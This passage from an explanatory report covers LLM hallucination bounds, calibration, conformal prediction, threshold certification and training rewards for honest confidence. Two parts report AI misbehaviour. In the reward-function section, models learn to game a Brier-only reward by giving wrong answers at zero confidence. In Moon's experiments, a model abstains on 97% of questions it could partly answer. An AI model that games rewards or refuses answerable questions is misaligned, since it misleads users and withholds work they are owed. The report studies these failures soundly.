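Here err is the share of the texts the model generates that contain an error, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of quiz items it gets wrong. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when erroneous texts far outnumber valid ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and the share of real text they make up.

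In a small example, 1,000 people each appear equally often in real text. There are 364,000 false statements about their birthdays and 2,000 valid ones, made up of 1,000 true dates and 1,000 sentences of the form "I don't know her birthday". The training data include the birthdays of 800 of the people and never contain "I don't know". A calibrated model assigns 80% of its probability to the 800 true birthdays in the training data and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over all possible dates for the other 200 people.

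Each of those guesses has a probability of 1 in 365,000, just below the cutoff of 1 in 364,000, so the model rejects them all, including the 200 true ones. Those true dates make up 20% of the valid half of the quiz, so err_iiv is 10%. The model accepts the 800 known statements, which have 80% of its probability and 80% of real text, so δ is zero. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 10% − 0.5% = 19.5%. The model's actual rate is 364/365 of 20%, or 19.9%.

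The example also shows where the factor of 2 comes from. True statements make up only half of the quiz, so rejecting 20% of them lowers the score by 10 percentage points. When the calibrated model writes its own statements, that 20% of probability must go to other statements about those people, almost all of which are false.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. Suppose the texts a model accepts make up 80% of real text, but the model gives them only 70% of its probability. Raising the probability of all of them by the same factor would improve its predictions, and ordinary training makes this simple adjustment. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the training loss with respect to that factor, so δ is zero when changing the factor can't reduce the loss. A δ of zero is a weak form of calibration, because even a useless model that gives every possible text the same probability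 achieves it.

### How far the 20% figure holds

Kalai and colleagues apply the theorem to arbitrary facts, this time with questions and with "I don't know" among the valid answers. With at least 99% probability over the training data,

err ≥ sr − 2 / |E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where sr is the share of the N training examples that answer a question answered nowhere else, and |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Their summary is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The correction terms make this approximate. For birthdays, 2/364 is about 0.5%. With a billion training examples, the term in N is also 0.5%, and the minimum is 19%. With a million examples it is almost 12%, and the minimum falls to about 8%.

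Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner that nearly attains the bound, so the bound can't be raised by much. The learner memorizes every answer in its training data and picks at random for questions that aren't in the data. Adding "I don't know" sentences to the training text isn't a cure, because a calibrated model copies their frequency. If people in the source say they don't know the answer to a question 30% of the time, the learner writes "I don't know" 30% of the time and makes up an answer the other 70%.

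The bound is proved for a simplified setting in which each fact has a single correct wording, the answers to different questions are unrelated, and users ask the same questions that appear in training. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. They report that later experiments by others largely confirm the relationship between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination; their own experiment with four chatbots was about scoring rules. The bound is also uninformative where facts are repeated. For capital cities, for example, the share of one-off facts is close to zero, and models rarely err.

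### Two meanings of calibration

These theorems concern how often a model generates each text, while the rest of this report is about how well a model's confidence in an answer matches its accuracy. A model can be calibrated in one sense and badly miscalibrated in the other.

Suppose post-training teaches the model in the birthday example to write "I don't know" about the 200 unfamiliar people. It now makes no errors. It also accepts those sentences as valid, so the texts it accepts have 100% of its probability but make up only 80% of real text. δ is therefore 20%, which puts the theorem's minimum error rate below zero, so the theorem no longer constrains the model. This happens because the model writes "I don't know" far more often than its training text did. Its confidence in its answers can still be perfectly calibrated, with 100% for the 800 dates it knows and 1/365 for any guess about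 the others.

The original model could also attach a confidence of 1/365 to each guess. It would then be calibrated in both senses and still produce falsehoods 20% of the time, but readers would have ample warning. The theorem therefore sets a minimum rate for hallucinations in a base model, but not for confident errors.

This explains the remark by Kalai and colleagues that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". They mean that an assistant shouldn't imitate the frequencies of its training text. A chart that Kalai and Vempala reprint is easy to misread for the same reason. It shows that GPT-4's confidence on a multiple-choice exam matched its accuracy closely before post-training and less closely afterwards. They say this fits their theory, but add that the chart measures confidence in exam answers, which their theorem doesn't cover. The theorem doesn't require post-training to make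 confidence in answers less reliable. Where that happens, an operator can apply the corrections for overconfidence described earlier.

OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the theorem states that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Its counterexample is a program that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does calculations with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

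Where abstention isn't allowed, calibration offers no escape. For multiple-choice questions with C options and one correct answer, Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

where opt is the lowest quiz error that any model of the given type can reach. There is no δ to absorb the errors. Their example is a model that sees only the last two words before the gap in "She lost it and was completely out of…" and the same sentence with "He". Both gaps follow "out of", so the model can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" comes next. It does no better than chance on the quiz, so opt is 1/2, and with two options it must get at least half of such sentences wrong.

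### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a list of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the usual version in four steps. Applied to a model that chooses among diagnoses, they are:

1. Take n cases with known diagnoses that the model hasn't trained on.
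2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the true diagnosis, so that a high score means a bad miss.
3. Sort the scores and find the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of lists that may miss the right answer.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score would be no higher than that.

With 99 cases and α = 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose the 90th score is 0.85. The list for a new patient then includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives pneumonia 62%, a blood clot in the lung 21% and heart failure 9%, the list contains pneumonia and the clot.

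The proof relies only on the order of the scores. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others, the score of that patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In that case the list contains the true diagnosis. The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated. Even if they are random noise, the lists will still contain the right answer 90% of the time, but only because they contain most of the possible diagnoses.

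Angelopoulos and Bates point out that this simple version tends to miss the right answer too often in hard subgroups and too rarely in easy ones. They describe an alternative that adds diagnoses, from most to least likely, until their combined probability reaches a limit set using the calibration cases. The list is longer when the model is unsure about a patient.

A list suits a doctor who is weighing diagnoses. A chatbot usually gives one answer or none, and a guarantee about lists doesn't apply to those single answers. Suppose a system makes one list of diagnoses for each of 1,000 patients, and 900 of the lists contain the right diagnosis. The system shows a diagnosis only when the list has a single entry. If 500 lists have one entry, all 100 lists without the right diagnosis could be among them. Then 20% of the answers people see would be wrong, even though the 90% guarantee holds.

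### Choosing a threshold with Learn then Test

For a system that answers or abstains, the operator needs a limit on selective risk, the error rate among the answers it gives. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a threshold as a series of statistical tests. The operator picks a maximum error rate α and a tolerated failure probability δ (unrelated to the miscalibration term above), and the procedure guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that the chosen threshold has a true error rate of at most α.

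For each candidate threshold, the operator starts from the hypothesis that the error rate is above α and looks for evidence against it. If the threshold lets through n calibration answers and k of them are wrong, the strength of the evidence is

p-value = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k)

The p-value is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate were exactly α. A small p-value means that luck is an unlikely explanation for the good result. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, use this exact binomial test in ProbeGuard, a system that decides when a medical model should abstain.

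Testing several thresholds gives luck several chances. The Bonferroni correction makes up for this by dividing δ by the number of thresholds. Fixed-sequence testing avoids the division. The operator sets the order of the tests in advance, usually from the strictest threshold to the most lenient, and stops at the first failure. Suppose an operator with 500 marked questions sets both α and δ to 5%:

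| Threshold | Answered | Errors | Observed error rate | p-value | Fixed-sequence result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 3.7% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 2.6% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 300 | 8 | 2.7% | 3.4% | Pass |
| 0.80 | 400 | 16 | 4.0% | 21% | Fail |

The operator can use a threshold of 0.85 and answer 60% of questions. At 0.80 the observed error rate is also below 5%, but a system with a true rate of 5% would do that well about one time in five. With the Bonferroni correction, every p-value would have to be below 1.25%, and the operator couldn't certify any threshold. The operator has to fix the order in which thresholds are tested before anyone looks at the results, or the guarantee fails.

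Learn then Test doesn't assume that a stricter threshold always has a lower error rate. It also works for losses between 0 and 1, with a different p-value formula, so a hospital could count a dangerous dose as 1 and a misspelled drug name as 0.05. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to several limits at once, which would allow one limit for all errors and a tighter one for errors about children.

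### How many marked answers a guarantee requires

If a threshold lets through n calibration answers with no errors, the p-value is (1 − α)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the operator needs 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which takes 299 answers. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 answers, or about 500 hours of work for a pharmacist who spends ten minutes marking each one.

These figures assume the model makes no errors. One error raises the number of answers needed for the 1% limit from 299 to 473, and a second raises it to 628. The figures also count only answered questions, so if the threshold lets through 60% of questions, an operator needs about 500 marked questions to get 299 answers.

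A system's true error rate also has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. At a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of answering 299 questions without a mistake. For a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about 0.035%, or one error in 2,800 answers. An operator who expects a few errors should therefore plan for a larger sample from the start, because adding questions until the result looks good would invalidate the test.

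The number of answers required also depends heavily on the choice of test. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) compares the exact binomial calculation with Hoeffding's bound, a simpler formula that adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the observed error rate. For the 1% limit and a perfect record, Hoeffding's bound requires 14,979 answers instead of 299. On a set of trivia questions with a 5% limit, it could not certify a threshold for six of the seven models in any of 100 random splits of the data. The exact calculation certified a threshold for four of the seven in every split.

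A service that gives a million answers a year could still make 10,000 mistakes under a certified error limit of 1%, or 1,000 under a limit of 0.1%. The limit also covers only what the graders count as errors. For the trivia questions, Dong and Shinnou's software marked an answer correct if it was similar enough to the reference sentence. A grader like that might well accept 100 mg in place of 10 mg, and the limit would then not cover dangerous mistakes like this.

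### Weak confidence signals

The guarantee holds however poor the model's confidence is, but the model may be able to answer very few questions. Of the two hypothetical models at the start of this report, A gave every answer 90% confidence, while B gave 98% to four-fifths of its answers and 58% to the rest. Suppose both answer 500 calibration questions, with error rates that match their confidence, and the error limit is 5%. Any threshold accepts either all of A's answers or none, and accepting all 500 fails the test because 50 are wrong, so A can answer none. B passes easily by answering only the 400 questions on which it has 98% confidence, with 8 errors and a p-value of 0.2%.

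B would not pass with a limit of 2%, even though its true error rate at that threshold is 2%, because the test is designed to reject a system exactly on the limit at least 95% of the time. An operator who needs proof that the error rate is at most 2% has to find a model whose true rate is below 2%.

Dong and Shinnou's results on a set of common-sense questions show how much the model matters. They used semantic entropy as the confidence signal and set an error limit of 10%. OpenChat-3.5 had an 18% error rate across all the questions and could answer 84% of them within the limit. Vicuna-13B had a 35% error rate and could answer only 13%. When they lowered the limit to 5%, they found no acceptable threshold for Vicuna-13B in 86 of 100 splits.

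In the 14 splits where it did find a certified threshold, its error rate on new questions averaged 5.5%, slightly over the limit. This is partly because the guarantee counts a split with no certified threshold as a success, so the few splits that pass may have done so by chance. Dong and Shinnou's published procedure also departs from their theorem. The theorem divides δ among a fixed list of thresholds, but the procedure tries every score in the calibration set at the full δ and continues after a failure. An operator who wants the guarantee should follow the theorem. A pass is also less trustworthy if it comes after many failed attempts with different prompts or models.

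### Guarantees for one patient

Even a sound certificate describes an average, as ECE does. If a system gives 10,000 answers with a 1% error rate, all 100 errors could be among 200 answers about a rare disease, and a patient with that disease would have a 50% chance of getting a wrong answer.

No method can remove this problem without further assumptions. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that if exact inputs never repeat, a method that guarantees a 90% chance of including the right answer for every single input must give uselessly broad answers. Consider a patient whose combination of age, symptoms and drugs has never occurred before. The right diagnosis might be A or B, and the calibration data would look the same in either case. A list with a 90% chance of containing the right diagnosis in both cases must include A and B each at least 90% of the time. The same is true of every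 other diagnosis, so the method is no more useful than listing every possible diagnosis for nine patients in ten and none for the rest.

Barber and colleagues showed that a weaker guarantee, such as 90% for every group that makes up at least 5% of patients, hardly helps when nobody names the groups beforehand. If 0.5% of all lists missed the right answer and those misses all fell in one group containing 5% of patients, 10% of that group's lists would be wrong. Guarding against every possible group therefore takes lists about as long as those needed for a 99.5% guarantee averaged over all patients.

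A doctor gets around the problem by assuming that similar patients have similar diseases. A statistical method can make the same assumption, but its guarantee then depends on the assumption being true, which is hardest to check for rare patients.

### Guarantees for named groups

An operator can do more for groups that it names in advance. Multicalibration requires a model's confidence to match its accuracy within each group on a list, even if the groups overlap. The usual algorithm looks for a group and a confidence level where confidence and accuracy differ, and corrects the confidence there. If answers about kidney patients have 90% confidence but are right 70% of the time, it lowers their confidence to 70%. This may worsen the calibration for patients over 75, many of whom have kidney disease, so the algorithm repeats the search across all the groups.

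The process must end, because each correction lowers the Brier score, which can't fall below zero. If a model gives 90% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time, lowering its confidence to 70% reduces the average penalty on those answers by 0.2², or 0.04. If every correction closes a gap of at least five percentage points between confidence and accuracy, and affects at least 1% of all answers, the overall score falls by at least 0.000025 each time. A model that starts with a Brier score of 0.1 can therefore be corrected at most 4,000 times.

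The main difficulty is collecting enough data. Checking ten levels of confidence with 100 marked answers at each takes 1,000 answers for one group. If the group accounts for 1% of questions, an operator who samples at random needs 100,000 marked questions to collect them. An operator who seeks out questions about that group needs far fewer marked questions, but then has to weight them correctly when estimating overall accuracy.

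Certifying an error rate for each group also requires many answers. With a 1% limit and 95% confidence for each group separately, ten separate groups need 299 answers each, or 2,990 in all. For 95% confidence that all ten limits hold together, each group needs 528, or 5,280 in all. Patients in a group that nobody listed get no extra protection from these limits.

### When the questions or the model change

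All of these guarantees assume that calibration questions and later questions come from the same distribution. Suppose a hospital uses a system that is wrong in 0.5% of its answers about adults and 10% of its answers about children. If children account for 2% of the answers, the overall error rate is 0.7%, and the system could be certified as having an error rate of at most 1%. If the hospital then opens a children's clinic and their share rises to 20%, the error rate becomes 2.4%. The confidence scores may not reflect this change.

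Separate certificates protect against this change, because if the error rate is below 1% for adults and below 1% for children, it is below 1% in any mixture of the two. The certificates don't help when the questions within a group change, for example because a new drug comes on the market or patients start asking questions that only doctors used to ask. Angelopoulos and Bates describe versions of conformal prediction for shifting data, but these require some knowledge of how the data are shifting.

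Updating the model also ends the guarantee, even if the questions stay the same, because Dong and Shinnou's theorem assumes that the model and its sampling settings are fixed. Companies often update the models behind their chatbots, and after each update an operator with a 1% limit would have to grade at least 299 new answers before relying on the old threshold again. A hospital that licenses its model from an outside company should therefore have a contract that requires notice of every update, so that staff don't rely on a guarantee that no longer applies.

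## Experiments that state or train an error penalty

A system with a certified threshold can answer many questions only if the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers have tried to improve models' decisions by stating the penalty for an error in the prompt, and by training with rewards that include this penalty. The models they start with are usually too confident.

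### How overconfident models are

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to answer questions and state the probability that each answer was right. The researchers preregistered their analysis plan. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The set included OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, so newer models may do better.

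The models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got 59% right, and underconfident on easier science and reading questions. This pattern matters more for safety than the average, which obscures it. Because these question sets differ in more than difficulty, Michael and colleagues also built a test called LifeEval. The model is told a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the person's age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probability comes from American life tables. On average, the models gave a 34% probability of being within one year, when the true figure was 10%, and an 81% probability of being within 20 years, when it was 92%.

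Psychologists have found the same hard-easy effect in people. Michael and colleagues explain that confidence falls as questions get harder, but accuracy falls faster. A hospital that fits one confidence correction to a mix of easy and hard questions could therefore leave its model overconfident on the hardest ones, where it makes the most errors.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were much better calibrated on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the other models. They also rounded less, giving a multiple of 5% in 61% of their confidence reports, compared with 91% for the other models. Rounding limits how strict a threshold can be. If a model only reports 90%, 95% or 100%, a threshold of 0.99 passes only the answers reported at 100%.

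Post-training may cause part of the overconfidence. Michael and colleagues suggest that people who rate answers prefer confident ones, but they didn't test this. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared the published training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models' developers first trained them to imitate example replies, then to produce the kind of reply that raters preferred. From the first stage to the second, the gap between confidence and accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions grew in all four models, by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy barely changed.

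Temperature scaling easily repaired this damage. Afterwards, calibration error differed by at most 1.5 points between the stages. AUROC had changed by at most 0.016. Preference training had made these models more like the hypothetical Model C, whose confidence is inflated but still ranks its answers in the right order. Moon also cites some studies in which later training made confidence more useful and others in which it made confidence less useful, so the effect probably depends on the training recipe.

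### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model does best by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even under WildBench's grading instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 points out of 10, while an answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

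Developers use these scores to choose between training methods and between models. Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it made almost four times as many errors. Subtracting only a tenth of a point per error would put GPT-5-mini first. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first comparison therefore came from declining to guess, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safer model.

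### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how its answer will be scored, which they call an open rubric. The model is instructed to abstain if its probability of being right is below a stated threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. This is equivalent to giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points.

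They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, at these three thresholds and at zero. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered nothing.

The experiment also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers the question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains. The table shows the results of this check when the prompt stated no scoring rule. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty, so they may be off by a percentage point due to rounding.

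| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check | Error rate among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 45% → 37% |

For every 100 questions, the check removed 30 of GPT-5's wrong answers and 7 of its right ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones. Both results are good for anyone who minds errors, but accuracy fell for all four models, so they would score lower on an accuracy leaderboard with the check than without it.

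With an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, where abstaining gains nothing, the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The result supports the claim that open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt such checks. It is weaker evidence that stating a penalty reduces a model's errors, since the check removed most of GPT-5's errors without a stated penalty. The check also takes three model calls per question instead of one, and it misses errors that a model repeats every time.

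### Whether models follow the number

A model that abstains more after reading a scoring rule may be applying the threshold, or it may just be reacting to the word "abstain". Moon designed an experiment to tell these apart, using 12 versions of the four small models, three from each, and 500 trivia questions. Some prompts contained only the rule from Kalai and colleagues. Others added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average share of questions on which the models abstained:

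| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it, so the stricter threshold made the models slightly less cautious. At 93%, abstention had little room to rise. But it also rose by at most 3.4 points in four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line.

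Decisions on individual questions were also inconsistent. A model that follows the rule may answer a question at a low threshold and decline it at a high one, but never the reverse. Without the added line, an average of 13.5% of questions broke this pattern across five thresholds, and 40% did for one model version. Small changes in wording had larger effects than changes in the threshold. At t = 0.75, the abstention rate was 35% with one paraphrase of the rule and 10% with another.

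To test whether the models failed because they couldn't estimate their own chances of being right, Moon gave them the estimate. Each prompt contained the model's own answer, a stated probability that it was correct, such as 70%, and a choice between giving the answer and abstaining. At 70%, the model should give the answer when the threshold t is 0.5 and abstain when t is 0.9. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, reached 0.46 and 0.31. Without a supplied probability, though, these two models abstained only about 3 percentage points more often at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.5.

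Moon tested only models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Kalai and colleagues tested much larger models, which did respond to the threshold, so Moon's results don't show that frontier models ignore it. Earlier studies that Moon reviews suggest large models follow it only loosely. In one, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer anything it had at least a 10% chance of getting right. In another, abstention hardly changed as the stated penalty grew.

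An operator who writes "answer only if you are 95% sure" in a prompt therefore can't assume that 95% of the answers will be right, or that changing the number to 99% will have any effect. A high abstention rate isn't reassuring either. With the added line, OLMo 3, one of the open models, declined 97% of Moon's questions at t = 0.5, but when it had to answer the questions it had declined, it got about a third of them right.

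### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model can't apply a threshold, software can apply it instead. Moon had each model answer every question, measured P(True) for each answer, and corrected that value with isotonic regression. The software then gave the answer only if the corrected value exceeded the threshold t.

At t = 0.5, this system answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right. With the added line in the prompt, the model answered 7% and got 82% of those right. Per 1,000 questions, the external threshold gives roughly 330 right and 130 wrong answers, and the prompt gives 60 right and 10 wrong. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, the external threshold is clearly better. At t = 0.75, the system with the external threshold answered 17% of questions, and the difference in score between the two methods was too small to distinguish from chance.

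These figures depend on a favourable condition, which is that the correction was fitted on marked answers to the same kinds of questions. Moon also fitted it on TriviaQA, a quiz collection, and applied it to PopQA, whose questions range from famous to obscure subjects. At t = 0.75 the system then answered 29% of questions and scored worse than if it had answered none. When fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the correction was too cautious but still beat the prompt at t = 0.5. A hospital that calibrates on common complaints and then sees rare ones is making the first, more dangerous kind of transfer.

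In a separate test with OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, about 200 marked answers were enough for the correction to prevent serious losses. Answering nothing scores zero, and uncorrected P(True) scored −0.89. A correction fitted to 100 marked answers raised the score to −0.04, one fitted to 200 raised it to 0.02, and using all 2,540 added another 0.01. The gain over answering nothing was small because no correction could supply facts that the model didn't know.

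### A reward for honest confidence

Developers often improve models with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the score depends only on whether the answer is right, any stated confidence earns the same reward, so training does not push the model to state its confidence accurately.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive a better reward from the threshold rule. The model states a confidence q, and the system gives its answer only if q is at least t. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and abstaining earns 2t − 1, which is what answering earns on average when the chance of being right is exactly t. The developer doesn't know which threshold each user will want, so the reward is the average over all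 thresholds from 0 to 1. The system answers at every threshold up to q and abstains at the rest. Abstaining contributes

∫ from q to 1 of (2t − 1) dt = q − q²

Answering contributes q if the answer is right and −q if it is wrong. The total reward is therefore 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

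The second term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the average reward is highest when the model reports its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, the average reward is 0.36 for reporting 60%, 0.27 for reporting 90% and 0.20 for reporting 100%. The first term, p², grows as the model gets more answers right, so the reward also encourages accuracy.

This reward equals one point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty. The point for a right answer is essential because, under the Brier penalty alone, a model that accurately reports a 60% chance of being right loses 0.24 points on average, while a model that writes nonsense and reports 0% confidence loses nothing. Kalai and colleagues note that the second model would also have a calibration error of zero, since it would always be wrong and always report 0% confidence.

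Models do learn this trick. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained a model of 3 billion parameters with different rewards. With only the Brier penalty, or only a logarithmic one, its accuracy was at most 0.03% on every question set. The table gives results for one set, in which the model had to answer from supplied texts after the researchers had removed two of them at random:

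| Reward | Easy questions right | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for a right answer | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| 1 point minus the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| 1 point minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the penalty did the most damage on hard questions, as expected from the arithmetic. An honest model then earns p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 50%, so a model can earn more on those questions by giving a wrong answer with no confidence. The same reward hardly affected accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another, so one successful test doesn't rule out the problem.

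Tan and colleagues prove which rewards give a model no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. In most of their experiments, these rewards kept accuracy close to that of ordinary training. One exception was a reward with the same formula as the BAS score at a single confidence level, whose penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%. On the harder set of mathematics problems, it cut accuracy on easy questions from 53% to 33%. A developer worried about confident errors in high-stakes uses might well choose this reward, so its effect on accuracy is worth checking.

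The comparison also supports the suspicion that ordinary training causes overconfidence. On the other mathematics set, the model rewarded only for right answers was the most overconfident of those tested. When training also included the Brier penalty, the model's confidence matched its accuracy well.

### What training on mathematics improved

Wu and colleagues first tried to train a model to abstain according to a threshold t stated in the prompt. They chose t at random for each prompt and penalized errors accordingly. The model abstained at about the same rate whatever the threshold, and abstained too often even when t was zero. They then switched to the reward derived above and applied the threshold outside the model.

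They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, and on SimpleQA, which is unrelated to mathematics. Calibration error in the table is a smoothed version of ECE.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME | Before this training | 29% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| BeyondAIME | Trained for right answers only | 36% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
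| BeyondAIME | Trained for right answers and honest confidence | 40% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| SimpleQA | Before this training | 6% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| SimpleQA | Trained for right answers and honest confidence | 6% | 0.46 | 0.70 |

On mathematics, the model became much better calibrated and better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, without losing accuracy. Its AUROC was well above GPT-5's 0.71, though the test had only 100 problems, so chance may have contributed to the difference.

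After the training, the model was better at ranking its SimpleQA answers by confidence, but it was still extremely overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.46 and an accuracy of 6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration error was similar, at 0.45, but GPT-5's was 0.10. Wu and colleagues say the SimpleQA results prove that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects, which seems too strong. An operator could correct the inflated confidence using answers marked right or wrong, but the better ranking would be of little use in a model that gets 94% of the questions wrong.

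Another result from the study may be useful for long answers. A reply about a drug might contain a dose, an interval and a warning, and only one of them may be wrong. Wu and colleagues trained versions of the model to state a confidence for each step of a solution, although they could automatically mark only the final result. Multiplying these confidences let the model remain overconfident about individual steps. Ten steps at 80% each give a product of 11%, which is suitably low for a wrong solution even though every step looks fairly safe. Using the lowest confidence instead forced the model to give its weakest step a low figure. This raised AUROC for individual steps from 0.62 to 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the product. GPT-5 judged which steps were right, so its mistakes affect these numbers.

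### Training the model or training a checker

Other researchers have returned to the harder problem of training a model to answer according to the threshold in its prompt. Moon trained OLMo 3 on prompts with t = 0.5 and t = 0.9 to answer only when its corrected P(True) exceeded the stated threshold. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, although a lower threshold should lead to more answers. Training at four thresholds instead of two corrected this, and the model answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75.

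Both versions lost the caution they had learned in training when Moon put a style instruction, "Keep your reply to a few words", before the question. The model trained at two thresholds went from answering 1% of questions at t = 0.75 to answering at least 93%, and the model trained at four thresholds also returned to answering 93%.

Moon also tried training OLMo 3 to state its corrected confidence as a number. In two of three attempts, the model learned to report 29% for almost every answer. The hypothetical Model A has the same flaw, since its confidence may be right on average but doesn't help users choose which answers to trust. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, so the failure isn't general.

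In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared training Qwen3-14B to abstain with training a separate checker. The first approach used reinforcement learning to reward the model according to thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 in its prompts. The second left the model unchanged and trained another copy on 8,000 marked answers to predict whether an answer was right. Software then released an answer only if the checker's calibrated probability exceeded the threshold.

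The tests used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which had not appeared in training. None of the changes to the reinforcement learning produced a consistent gain, though the researchers' budget limited each run to 504 training questions. The checker did better. On TriviaQA, a system using the original model's calibrated P(True) answered 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of its answers were wrong. With the checker, the system answered 30.9%, and 14.5% were wrong. Per 1,000 questions, both versions would make about 45 errors, but the version with the checker would give roughly 265 right answers instead of 155. Since recalibration doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, the checker had probably learned something new about which ones were likely to be wrong.

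The gain was smaller on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions. The checker still beat the original system there, but both scored below a system that answers nothing. Terven and colleagues had fitted every correction on TriviaQA and did not refit them for NQ-Open. Their software also marked an answer wrong unless it matched one of the listed wordings, which can understate a system's accuracy. The TriviaQA result held in a partial check by people.

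### Whether the gains carry over to medicine and law

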